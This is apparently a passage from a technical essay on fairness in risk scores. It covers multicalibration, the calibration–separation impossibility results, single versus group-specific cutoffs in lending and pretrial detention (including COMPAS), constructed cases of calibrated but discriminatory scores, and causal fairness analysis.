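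Another approach is to collect better features. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021), in a version revised after the US Supreme Court struck down affirmative action in university admissions, proposes gathering more data about individuals in disadvantaged groups. In the three-part split, this can reduce the missing information without using the protected attribute. At the invented college, an extra record showing which kind of strength matters for each applicant would work as well as knowing their group.

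### Calibration for many overlapping groups

A score can be calibrated for each race and each sex but miscalibrated for every combination of the two. Suppose a population has equal numbers of black women, black men, white women and white men, and everyone has a score of 0.3. If 20 percent of black women and white men default, compared with 40 percent of black men and white women, the default rate is 30 percent for each race and each sex. But the score is ten percentage points too high for black women and white men, and ten points too low for black men and white women.

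Multicalibration requires a score to be approximately calibrated for every group in a large collection, including groups that overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). They show that such a score exists for any collection of sufficiently large groups, and that it need be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. They also note that any score close enough to the true probabilities on average is multicalibrated.

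One common definition uses auditor functions. An auditor c takes a person's features and score and returns a number between −1 and 1. A score S is multicalibrated up to an error γ if

| E[ c(X, S) · (Y − S) ] | ≤ γ

for every auditor in the collection. To check women over 60 with scores near 0.3, for instance, c would be 1 for these women and 0 for everyone else.

An auditor that finds a violation also provides a correction. Suppose the auditor of the lender's blind score has access to group membership, and let c be 1 in group b and −1 in group a. The default rate is 0.1 above the average score in group b and 0.1 below it in group a, so the violation is 0.1. Adding 0.1 × c to the blind score produces the optimal aware score and reduces the average squared error by 0.01.

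In general, correcting a violation of size γ in this way lowers the squared error by at least γ². The error can't fall below zero, so a procedure that keeps correcting violations must eventually stop. Multicalibration therefore doesn't have to make a score less accurate, although the corrected score may be more complex.

### When ordinary training is enough

The same correction explains why large models may not need a separate procedure. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) considers the most accurate neural network with n nodes. If a small network with k nodes can detect a violation of size γ in the n-node network's scores, attaching it as a correction produces a network with roughly n + k nodes whose squared error is lower by γ². The lowest possible error is at most 1 and never rises as networks grow, so it can't drop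 this much at very many sizes, and at most sizes the most accurate network has no such violation.

By the theorem, for all but at most (k + 2)/α network sizes, any network whose loss is within ε of the lowest for its size is multicalibrated up to √(α + ε) for every group that a network with k nodes can identify. If k is 100 and α is 0.01, this guarantee may fail at up to 10,200 sizes. At every other size, a network with the lowest loss has violations of at most about 0.1.

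Unlike the inequality of Liu and colleagues, this result doesn't require the network's predictions to be close to the true probabilities, but it does assume that training finds almost the best network of its size for the whole population. Błasiok and colleagues note that they haven't proved this for the algorithms people use or for limited data, and they warn against concluding that "fairness comes for free". The argument also requires a model family that can represent the corrected predictions. Logistic regression can't, and even the most accurate logistic regression model may not be calibrated for the population as a whole. The argument therefore doesn't guarantee the good results with logistic regression on Adult, which were found by experiment.

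Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested how much calibration error remains after ordinary training. They used five tabular, two text and two image datasets, and chose between 10 and 20 overlapping groups in each. On the tabular data, they trained more than 1,000 models and ran correction procedures over 40,000 times. Their main measure was the worst calibration error in any group.

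Models that were calibrated overall tended to be well calibrated within groups too. On MEPS, a US survey of medical spending, a simple neural network had a worst-group error of 0.086. The better of two multicalibration procedures reduced it to 0.076, a drop within the variation between runs. Logistic regression and random forests started at 0.083, and neither procedure improved them. Naive Bayes, a simpler method that is often overconfident, started at 0.287, and multicalibration reduced this to 0.104. But isotonic regression alone, which applies the same conversion table to everyone's scores whatever their group, reduced it to 0.122.

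These results support the idea that ordinary training produces most of the calibration across groups, but they don't show that training alone is enough. The neural network's error on MEPS was 0.024 for the population and more than three times as large for the worst group. The correction procedures did not reliably fix this, probably because they need more data than small groups provide. Part of the worst group's measured error will also be noise, since the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

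Mortgage applications were an exception. Multicalibration reduced the worst-group error by 0.03 to 0.07 for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. The best results for neural networks required setting aside 40 percent of the training data for the correction, which lowered accuracy by about 2 percent.

The corrections also helped more with text and images, where one of the two procedures reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments. In one of these, Hansen and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to detect toxic comments. The groups included comments that mention Muslims. The correction reduced the worst-group error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032. The largest model in the study had about 90 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

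They also provide little information about a chatbot's estimates of someone's risk of default. The inequality of Liu and colleagues applies to these estimates, as it does to any score, but it is useful only if the excess risk is small. There is no particular reason to expect a model that nobody trained on loan outcomes to come close to the optimal score, so its calibration in each group has to be measured.

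Measuring calibration across many groups is difficult. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) points out that a small group can be badly calibrated and barely affect the usual measure, which averages over the whole population. If a group makes up 1 percent of the population and its scores are ten percentage points too low, the measured violation is only 0.001. Dividing by the group's size solves this but makes the estimates for small groups noisy. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) compares measures with and without signal-to-noise weighting, using data from the American Community Survey and a 1998 data-mining competition.

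Hansen and colleagues note that almost any imperfect score is miscalibrated for some group, such as the people whose outcomes it predicted wrongly. A claim that a score is multicalibrated therefore means little without a list of the groups.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) cites a recent proof that, even for a fixed list, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times in the circle problem with its single attribute. The paper itself proves that estimating the multicalibration error of an existing score can be computationally harder than learning a new multicalibrated score, so an outside auditor may face a harder computational problem than the developer did.

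## Why decisions based on the optimal score have unequal error rates

A lender or a judge deciding whether to release a defendant has to turn a score into a yes or a no. The rule that makes the best use of the optimal score applies one cutoff to everyone. This rule tends to produce a higher false positive rate in one group than in another, even if the score is perfectly calibrated in both.

### The same cutoff for everyone

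In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) derive this rule for detention before trial. Let Y be 1 if a defendant would commit a violent crime after release, and let p be the probability of this given everything on record. A rule d equals 1 for the people it detains and 0 for everyone else. Detention prevents a crime if Y is 1, and it costs c in either case, where c is the harm of one detention as a fraction of the harm of one crime. The average net benefit of the rule is

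E[Y·d − c·d] = E[d·(p − c)].

Each detained person adds p − c to this average, so the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk is above c and nobody else. A person's group affects the decision only through its effect on p. If a detention does a fifth as much harm as a crime (c = 0.2), the judge should detain a man with a risk of 0.25 and release a woman with a risk of 0.15, and do the opposite if their risks were swapped.

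The derivation assumes that every detention does the same harm. Detaining the only carer of young children does more harm, which would justify a higher cutoff for that person. The derivation also leaves out long-term effects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention that lending more readily to a minority that has long lacked investment might bring benefits over time.

They also show that the best rule for a judge who must keep false positive rates equal across groups is still a cutoff on risk, but usually a different one for each group. Suppose a rule instead detains ten people with a risk of 0.2 and releases 16 people from the same group with a risk of 0.5. Each set contains eight people who would commit no crime, so swapping the two sets leaves the false positive rate unchanged. The swap prevents eight crimes instead of two and requires six more detentions, a net gain of 6 − 6c, which is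 positive because c is below 1. Any rule that isn't a cutoff can be improved by a swap like this.

Suppose the lender with 400 borrowers earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $300 on each default. It breaks even at a default risk of 0.25, so it refuses everyone with a score of 0.3 or more.

| Group | Refused | Default rate among the refused | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
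| a | 100 of 200 | 30% | 44% | 25% |
| b | 200 of 200 | 40% | 100% | 0% |

Of the people who would repay, 70 of the 160 in group a and all 120 in group b get no loan. The lender makes $6,000, all from members of group a with clean records.

The lender could bring the false positive rates to 44 and 42 percent by raising the cutoff for group b to 0.5, so that it refused only people with a missed payment. Its profit would fall to $4,000, and a borrower with a risk of 0.3 would get a loan in group b but not in group a. The blind score leads to the same decisions, because it gives 0.2 to everyone with a clean record and 0.4 to everyone else.

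### Infra-marginality

A cutoff determines what happens to the marginal person, whose risk is just high enough for refusal. Error rates are averages that also include people far from the margin. If the score R is calibrated and the cutoff is t, then in group a

outcome rate among the flagged = E[R | R ≥ t, A = a],

false positive rate = E[(1 − R)·1{R ≥ t} | A = a] / E[1 − R | A = a],

where 1{R ≥ t} is 1 for people at or above the cutoff and 0 for everyone else. Both quantities depend on how risk is distributed within the group, and a shared cutoff does nothing to make them equal.

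Economists call this problem infra-marginality. It arose in research on human decision makers, such as police officers who choose which cars to search. Researchers can't observe an officer's cutoff, so they try to infer it from average outcomes, which can differ between groups even if the officer applies the same cutoff to both. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that an algorithm's cutoff is directly observable, so error rates are a roundabout way to check whether it is the same for everyone.

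Error rates can differ between two groups even when their base rates are the same. Suppose both have a base rate of 30 percent. In the first group, half the people have a risk of 0.2 and half have a risk of 0.4. In the second, half have a risk of 0.1 and half have a risk of 0.5. A cutoff of 0.45 flags nobody in the first group and half of the second, so the false positive rates are 0 and 36 percent.

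### Why calibration and separation conflict

In that example a different score could have satisfied both criteria, because giving everyone 0.3 is calibrated and treats the groups identically. When base rates differ, no imperfect score can do this. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove it with one equation for each group. Let μ be the group's base rate, x the average score of members without the outcome, and y the average score of members with it. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so

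(1 − μ)x + μy = μ, which rearranges to x = [μ / (1 − μ)] · (1 − y).

Separation requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, so do the odds μ/(1 − μ), and both equations can hold only if x is 0 and y is 1. Prediction is then perfect, with a score of 1 for everyone who has the outcome and 0 for everyone else.

The result also applies to scores that are sufficient but not calibrated, because a single conversion table can calibrate such a score, and any score that satisfies separation still satisfies it after the conversion. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version: a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

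With the optimal aware score, the lender's borrowers have these averages:

| Group | Odds of default | Average score of those who repay | Average score of those who default |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| b | 2/3 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Members of group b who will repay have a higher average score than members of group a who will default.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. Within a group, a rule correctly flags a share μ(1 − FNR) and wrongly flags a share (1 − μ)FPR. The ratio of wrong to correct flags is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

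FPR = [μ / (1 − μ)] · [(1 − PPV) / PPV] · (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same predictive value but different base rates, at least one of their error rates must differ.

The formula also explains the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates. In Chouldechova's data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. With equal predictive values and false negative rates, those base rates would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The ratio in ProPublica's figures was about 1.9. COMPAS also detected a larger share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which multiplied the ratio by about 1.4, while its slightly higher predictive value for black defendants reduced it by about 15 percent. Chouldechova calculates that equalising both predictive values and false positive rates would mean missing around 70 percent of black reoffenders,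 compared with 28 percent in ProPublica's analysis.

### How large the gap must be

Liu and colleagues put a number on the conflict. They define the separation gap of a score S as

sep(S) = E| E[S | Y, A] − E[S | Y] |,

the average distance between the mean score of people with the same outcome and group and the mean score of everyone with that outcome. For the optimal aware score R,

sep(R) ≥ { E[R(1 − R)] / Var(Y) } · E| q_A − q |,

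where q_A is the base rate of a person's group and q is the overall base rate. The fraction in curly brackets is the share of the outcome's variance that the available information can't predict. For the lender it is 0.19/0.21, and each group's base rate is 0.1 from the overall rate, so the gap must be at least 0.09. The actual gap equals this minimum.

For a trained score, the lower bound on the separation gap falls by 2√(excess risk / κ), where κ is the same constant as in the calibration inequality. A model that approaches the optimal score therefore can't also approach separation. The lender's blind score is far enough from the optimum that the bound allows its separation gap of only 0.005, but its calibration gap is 0.1.

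Elzayn and Goldin express this exchange as an exact equation. It applies to any score Z that is calibrated for the population as a whole, provided the outcome is yes or no. Let G be 1 for members of group b and 0 for members of group a. Then

E[Cov(Y, G | Z)] + E[Cov(Z, G | Y)] = E[(Y − Z)²] · D,

where D = P(G = 1 | Y = 1) − P(G = 1 | Y = 0).

The first term measures miscalibration, the difference between the groups' outcome rates at each score, with more weight on scores that many people from both groups share. The second term measures imbalance, the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome, with similar weights. D is how much more common group b is among people with the outcome than among people without it.

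The proof only rearranges covariances. Since E[Y | Z] = Z, miscalibration equals Cov(Y, G) − Cov(Z, G). For a yes-or-no outcome, imbalance equals Cov(Z, G) − D·Cov(Z, Y). Their sum is Cov(Y, G) − D·Cov(Z, Y), which equals D·[Var(Y) − Var(Z)]. For a calibrated score, Var(Y) − Var(Z) is the average squared error.

For the lender, D is 0.238.

| Score | Squared error | Miscalibration | Imbalance | Total |
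|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 0.19 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Blind | 0.20 | 0.050 | −0.002 | 0.048 |
| Group average | 0.20 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

Leaving out the group removes the imbalance but creates slightly more miscalibration. Elzayn and Goldin call the total of the two an unfairness budget. They conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, since a more accurate score has a smaller total. They tested methods for making models fairer on COMPAS and three other datasets. The methods mostly reduced one kind of unfairness by increasing another, and those that reduced accuracy tended to increase the total.

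I would not read much into the total by itself. Gaps in opposite directions cancel, as they do for the blind score, so the total can be small even when the gaps are large. The lender's choice between 0.045 and 0.048 also matters much less than its choice between miscalibration and imbalance.

The conflict can disappear if the outcome has more than two values. Suppose the share of a loan that a lender loses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the features show only whether it will exceed one half. The score is then 0.25 or 0.75. Suppose also that group b makes up 10 percent of the borrowers with the lower score and 90 percent of those with the higher one, and that group membership is otherwise unrelated to losses. The average loss is then 0.3 in group a and 0.7 in group b. The score still gives the correct average loss in both groups, and two people with the same loss always have the same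 score. Elzayn and Goldin, who devised this example, also give conditions under which the conflict returns.

### Partial compromises

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, relax separation by requiring a calibrated score to equalize only one kind of error across groups. Where this is possible, the best method is to replace the scores of randomly chosen members of the lower-error group with that group's base rate until the errors match. The score remains calibrated but becomes less informative. The researchers find their own solution unsatisfactory because chance would decide whose medical or criminal risk estimate is withheld.

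The lender can't do even this. Under any calibrated score, members of group b who repay must average at least 0.38, while those in group a can't average more than 0.2, their group's base rate.

Another compromise requires the score to be calibrated but only the decisions to have equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that a calibrated score can sometimes produce equal error rates at a shared cutoff. This requires that there be a decision rule with equal error rates under which, in each group, the flagged people have an average risk at or above the cutoff and the others have an average risk below it.

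Suppose the lender's costs changed so that its cutoff was 0.45. With the optimal score, it would refuse only the members of group b with a missed payment. If a developer instead gave everyone in group b a score of 0.4, the score would still be calibrated, and the lender would approve everyone in both groups. The error rates would be equal because the lender could no longer tell which hundred loans were likely to lose money. At the original cutoff of 0.25, no calibrated score would equalize the error rates this way, because everyone in group b has a risk of at least 0.3.

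Richer data make it easier to find calibrated scores that lead to equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar removed the gap in error rates from COMPAS while keeping its scores calibrated. They also simulated a lender, using a US survey with more than 1,800 features to predict whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities. They compared people with and without education beyond secondary school.

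| Method | Creditworthy people approved, more / less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score, all features | 80% / 66% | 0.517 |
| Calibrated score with equal approval of the creditworthy | 73% / 73% | 0.532 |
| Most accurate score without sensitive features | 60% / 52% | 0.591 |

Their method cost the lender something, but it was better for the lender and for creditworthy people in both groups than leaving out the sensitive features. The conflict remains because the decisions still have unequal predictive values, as Chouldechova's formula requires.

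Developers could also settle for approximate versions of both criteria. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett measure how far a score departs from each. If the features reveal the protected attribute, the best available combinations of the two departures form a smooth curve, and a developer who starts from full sufficiency can make the first reduction in the separation gap with little loss of sufficiency. If the features don't reveal the attribute, full sufficiency may be impossible. This is true of the lender's payment records. However the lender groups or randomises them, the default rate at each score is 20 percentage points higher in group b.

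### Decisions that keep sufficiency

A single cutoff can also violate sufficiency, as the lender's refusals illustrate. In their paper on decisions from calibrated scores, Benger and Ligett find the most accurate decisions that restore it. For each group, they map the pairs of outcome rates, among people who are flagged and people who are not, that a rule based on the score can achieve. A sufficient rule must give every group the same pair, and the best such pair lies on the edge of the region where the groups' maps overlap. This pair is usually in the interior of at least one group's map, so that group's rule has to combine a cutoff with some random decisions.

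Under the most accurate unrestricted rule for FICO credit scores, 91 percent of approved white applicants and 79 percent of approved black applicants repaid. Among refused applicants, 20 percent of white and 13 percent of black people would have repaid. Under the best sufficient rule, the repayment rate in both groups was 91 percent for approved applicants and 23 percent for refused applicants, and accuracy fell from 88.2 to 86.8 percent. For predicting Californians' incomes, with sex as the protected attribute, accuracy fell only from 81.9 to 81.7 percent.

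For COMPAS, the best sufficient rule flags every black defendant with a score of 5 or more. The rule is partly random for white defendants, so some with scores of 5 or more would not be flagged.

The lender's only sufficient rules approve everyone in one group and refuse everyone in the other. A rule that approves some members of group b and refuses others must give one of those decisions to people with an average risk above 40 percent. Nobody in group a has a risk above 30 percent, so no pair of rates is possible for both groups. Approving one whole group and refusing the other is sufficient because each decision then contains members of only one group.

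### Detention in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effects of different decision rules in Broward County, using 3,377 of the defendants in ProPublica's data. They trained their own model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. The model left out race, but adding race did not improve its predictions, so a score that used race would probably have given similar results.

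The researchers assumed that the court would detain 30 percent of defendants. A single cutoff would then detain 40 percent of black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among those who were not arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32 percent of black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants.

The researchers then found the best rule under each of three constraints, again detaining 30 percent.

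| Constraint | Detainees whom a single cutoff would release | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The increases are relative to the violent crime that released defendants would commit under a single cutoff. They are averages over 100 random splits of a fairly small dataset, for one county and one detention rate, so the exact percentages are not a reliable guide to other counties or detention rates. A court could also narrow the gap rather than eliminate it, which would increase violent crime by less.

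### Different risks or an unfair burden

Corbett-Davies and colleagues attribute the gap in false positive rates to the groups' different distributions of risk. More black defendants in Broward County had high scores, partly because more of them had prior arrests. On this reading, the gap doesn't show that the court held black defendants to a different standard.

A change to the lender's example supports them. Suppose 160 people with no risk of default join group b. The lender approves them all and treats everyone else as before, but the group's false positive rate falls from 100 to 43 percent, just below group a's. A measure that can change this much while the lender treats existing borrowers the same is a poor test of whether the lender treats them fairly.

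But the 120 people in group b who would have repaid still have no loans. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the complaint on behalf of such people: they have done nothing to warrant higher scores than people in the other group who behave the same way. Chouldechova calculates what this can cost them. If a court gives a longer sentence to everyone with a high-risk label, the difference in average sentence between black and white defendants who don't reoffend is

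(longer sentence − shorter sentence) × (difference in false positive rates).

ProPublica found false positive rates of 45 percent for black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. If a high-risk label meant a twelve-month sentence and a low-risk label meant none, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not. More serious records explain only part of this gap. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge, Chouldechova still found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 1.7 times as high for black defendants as for white ones.

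Both readings seem right to me, because the single cutoff holds everyone to the same standard of risk, but the people harmed by the uncertainty in its predictions belong disproportionately to one group. Group-specific cutoffs would shift some of that harm to lower-risk people in the other group and to the victims of additional crimes.

The harm also depends on what a false positive leads to. If a high-risk label brings help instead of punishment, a higher false positive rate means more help for people who would have managed without it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that a court can keep a single cutoff and still reduce the burden by collecting better information, raising the cutoff for everyone, or replacing jail with community supervision.

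## Constructed cases in which a calibrated score discriminates

Whoever designs a risk score decides how much of each person's record it uses, and can favour or harm a group by using less of the record for its members. The scores can still be calibrated, and a court that applies one cutoff to them will seem to hold everyone to the same standard. The designer can do this even if the court records every outcome correctly.

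### Ignoring the records of one group

Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release all white defendants, including the dangerous ones. He announces a neutral rule of detaining anyone with a risk above 30 percent. In both racial groups, 20 percent of defendants would reoffend. For black defendants, his algorithm uses prior arrests and other information to assign risks of 10, 20 or 40 percent. For white defendants, it ignores the individual record and assigns everyone 20 percent.

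An average of 20 percent requires twice as many black defendants at 10 percent as at 40 percent. With 1,000 defendants in each group, the numbers could be:

| Group | Score | Defendants | Would reoffend | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.1 | 400 | 40 | Release |
| Black | 0.2 | 400 | 80 | Release |
| Black | 0.4 | 200 | 80 | Detain |
| White | 0.2 | 1,000 | 200 | Release |

The score is calibrated in both groups. Black and white defendants share only one score, 0.2, and in each group 20 percent of the defendants with that score reoffend. No white defendant has a score of 0.4, so an auditor cannot compare the black defendants in jail with white defendants who have the same score.

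If the white defendants' records contain the same spread of risk, 200 of them also have a 40 percent chance of reoffending. The court releases these 200 and detains 200 black defendants who are no more dangerous. The false positive rate is 15 percent for black defendants and zero for white defendants, but such gaps also occur when no one withholds information, so this one wouldn't prove that the official had withheld anything.

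### Redlining

Lenders who practised redlining based loan decisions on little more than where an applicant lived, to turn away creditworthy members of minorities. This reverses the detention example, because the lenders ignored information about the group they wanted to harm.

Suppose 1,000 black and 1,000 white people apply for loans in a city with two districts. In both districts, 10 percent of applicants with good credit records default, and 50 percent of those with bad records do. Within each district, the share of good records is the same for both races.

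| District | Black applicants | White applicants | Good records | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 200 | 800 | 80% | 18% |
| South | 800 | 200 | 50% | 30% |

A bank that looks only at the district gives everyone in the north a score of 0.18 and everyone in the south 0.30. Both scores match the actual risk for both races. If the bank breaks even at a risk of 25 percent, it lends to everyone in the north and nobody in the south, and so approves 80 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of black applicants. If it used credit records instead, it would approve 74 percent of white applicants and 56 percent of black applicants.

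*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* states two assumptions behind this strategy. The first is that Black and white applicants from the same district default at similar rates, which makes the score calibrated. The second is that Black applicants live disproportionately in districts with high default rates, so the score harms them.

Without the first assumption, a calibration test could expose the bank. Suppose that in the south 26 percent of black applicants default, compared with 46 percent of white applicants. The district's overall rate is still 30 percent, but a score of 0.30 is wrong for both races. A bank that knew applicants' race could correct this with scores of 0.26 and 0.46, which are calibrated, but it would still refuse everyone in the south.

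Redlining costs the bank money. If the bank gains $100 on each repaid loan and loses $300 on each default, then at the original default rates it would make $78,000 using credit records but only $28,000 using districts. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, in which a decision maker gives up some of what it is supposed to pursue to avoid dealing with a group. A competitor or shareholder might notice the $50,000 difference, but only by examining the credit records that the score leaves out.

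Ignoring individual records can help or harm a group, depending on which side of the cutoff its average risk falls. The white defendants' average risk was below the cutoff, so ignoring their records freed all of them. The southern district's average was above it, so ignoring credit records excluded everyone there.

### Adding noise and recalibrating

Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a general method that doesn't require a convenient variable like the district. The designer starts with accurate risk estimates, adds random noise to the estimates for one group, and then fits a new model that predicts the outcome from the noisy estimates. The new scores cluster around the group's average because a noisy estimate is weak evidence that a person differs from that average.

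How tightly they cluster depends on the amount of noise. If m is the group's average risk, the best linear conversion of a noisy estimate N into a score is

m + k(N − m), where k = Var(risk) / [Var(risk) + Var(noise)].

Suppose the average risk is 0.2, the standard deviation of risk is 0.1, and the standard deviation of the noise is 0.5. Then k is about 0.04, so someone with a true risk of 0.4 typically gets a score of 0.21. To reach a cutoff of 0.3, they would need noise almost five standard deviations above its average. Almost nobody in the group would be detained, whatever their record.

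If the conversion fits the data well, the new scores are calibrated, since they are outcome rates given coarser information. An auditor who sees only scores and outcomes can't tell whether the designer added the noise or the original records were poor.

Also requiring equal false positive rates wouldn't solve the problem. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* shows this using Broward County data and a cutoff of 25 percent. The researchers merged more and more low-risk and high-risk black defendants, giving each merged group its average risk, until the black false positive rate fell to match the white rate. By then, the black defendants above the cutoff were no longer the riskiest ones, and a black defendant who went on to reoffend had a higher score than one who did not in only 57 percent of random pairs, compared with 76 percent originally and 50 percent for guessing.

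### Calibrated categories with different cutoffs

Many tools report a category such as "high risk" instead of a probability. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* points out that a designer can then use a different cutoff for each group and still pass a calibration test on the categories. For example, suppose the true risks in two groups of 500 defendants are as follows:

| Group | Labelled "low risk" | Labelled "high risk" |
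|---|---|---|
| a | 200 people at 10%, 100 at 40% | 200 people at 50% |
| b | 300 people at 20% | 100 people at 30%, 100 at 70% |

In both groups, 20 percent of people labelled low risk and 50 percent of those labelled high risk reoffend. A court that detains everyone labelled high risk will jail members of group b with a 30 percent risk and release members of group a with a 40 percent risk. The high-risk label is still calibrated in group b because the 30 percent and 70 percent risks of the people who receive it average to 50 percent.

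### A score that ranks people backwards

If r is the true risk, the score 1 − r satisfies sufficiency. Everyone with a score of 0.9 has a risk of 10 percent, whatever their group. For the lender with 400 borrowers, the reversed scores are 0.9 and 0.7 in group a and 0.7 and 0.5 in group b. If the lender treated these scores as default risks and approved only the borrowers with the lowest score, it would lend only to members of group b who had missed a payment. Half of them would default, and the lender would lose $10,000.

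*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls this score calibrated, meaning that it satisfies sufficiency, even though it assigns 10 percent to people whose risk is 90 percent. An auditor would find the error by plotting outcome rates against scores, but not by checking only that the groups' rates agree at each score. Relabelling the reversed score's values easily repairs it, but no relabelling can recover the information that noise or redlining removes.

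### Checking whether a score uses the available information

Since a calibrated score can be far from optimal, a calibration test can't show whether a designer used the available information. An auditor needs the original records to check this. If the designer did use that information, the records shouldn't improve the prediction once the score and group are known. In the detention example, the auditor would see from prior arrests that the white defendants with a score of 0.2 include some with a risk of 10 percent and others with a risk of 40 percent.

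This check fails if the designer never collected the relevant information. Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend inspecting the algorithm itself as well as its decisions. In 2017 they knew of no evidence that any organisation had deliberately ignored relevant information when building a risk score, but carelessness can have the same effect. They found that a standard statistical model predicted violent reoffending in Broward County slightly better than COMPAS did, although COMPAS had not been designed specifically for that county. They also warn that dropping a feature because it predicts less well for a minority, as housing stability might, can inadvertently work like redlining, even though this common practice is meant to be fair.

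### Two causes behind the same data

Even when a score is known to be optimal, no one can tell from the scores, groups and outcomes why one group's scores are higher. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) prove this in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* by constructing two scenarios that produce identical data.

In the first scenario, a person's group predicts whether they will repay a loan, and their financial history provides further evidence. Among people who repay, histories look the same in both groups, and the same is true among people who don't. The optimal score combines the history with the group, or with a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. Two people with the same history but from different groups therefore get different scores, which looks like profiling. In the second scenario, repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is wealthier. The optimal score uses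 wealth alone, so equally wealthy people get the same score whatever their group.

To make the two match, Hardt and colleagues code the group A and the outcome Y as 1 or −1. Let Y = 1 mean repayment here, and let half the population belong to each group. In the first scenario, the probability of repayment in group a is

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2a)),

which is 88 percent in one group and 12 percent in the other. The history H equals Y plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds of repayment are

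e^(2A) × e^(2H) = e^(2(A + H)).

The optimal score is therefore R = A + H, and a person with score R repays with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2R)). Someone with a history of 0.5 has a 95 percent chance of repaying in the first group and 27 percent in the second.

In the second scenario, the optimal score R is wealth. Hardt and colleagues give wealth the same distribution in each group that A + H had in the first scenario, and the probability of repayment depends on R by the same formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−2R)). Scores, groups and outcomes therefore have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so any test that uses only these three must give the same result in both. The optimal score satisfies sufficiency and violates separation in each scenario.

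A regulator who required separation would ban the use of the group in the first scenario and require it in the second. In the first, the best score that satisfies separation is H, which ignores the group. In the second, the best such score is wealth minus A, which lowers the scores of the wealthier group and raises those of the poorer one.

Recording more features doesn't settle which scenario is real, because a dataset containing the group, the history and wealth, with wealth always equal to A + H, is compatible with both. *Classification* makes the same point about all criteria that depend only on the joint distribution of features, group, score and outcome. These criteria can't distinguish a gap caused by a spiteful decision maker from one caused by inequality elsewhere in society.

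The two scenarios match only because Hardt and colleagues chose the distributions carefully. A real auditor usually knows what a feature means, and few people would confuse annual income with a great-great-grandfather's profession, but that knowledge comes from outside the data. Hardt and colleagues conclude that a test like theirs can't prove a score fair or unfair. They regard sufficiency as evidence that a score uses the protected attribute for prediction, not that it protects people from discrimination based on that attribute.

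### What a causal analysis adds

A causal analysis begins with a diagram of which variables influence which others. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) use the standard fairness model, a general diagram they introduced in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022). It contains three routes by which a protected attribute can be related to an outcome. The direct route has no recorded variable in between. The indirect route passes through variables that the attribute affects, such as education. The spurious route passes through background factors, such as age, that are associated with the attribute but not caused by it.

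Plečko and Bareinboim use this model to explain what sufficiency, which they call predictive parity, means in causal terms. Suppose that belonging to group b raises a driver's insurance claims by $50, and that an insurer's optimal linear prediction takes this into account. Among customers with predicted claims of $500, those in group b would have had claims $50 lower if they had belonged to group a. Those in group a have the same prediction without the extra $50, so their other characteristics must add $50 more to their claims than group b's do. The two differences cancel, and both groups have average claims of $500. The attribute affects the score, but the score satisfies sufficiency because this effect matches the attribute's effect on claims.

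They turn this into a test for each route. If society or a court permits a route, the attribute's effect on the score along that route must equal its effect on the outcome. Otherwise, the attribute must have no effect on the score along that route. Many rules lie between sufficiency, which results from permitting every route, and independence, which results from permitting none.

Even when a causal route from a protected attribute to the outcome is permitted, decisions based on a calibrated score can differ between groups far more than past outcomes did. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, under the same causal assumptions, the optimal score has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects as the outcome. They describe a company that used to hire 49 percent of the women and 51 percent of the men who applied. If the company knows only an applicant's sex, the optimal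 scores for predicting who would have been hired are 0.49 for women and 0.51 for men, and both are calibrated. If it now hires everyone who scores above 0.5, it hires every man who applies and no women.

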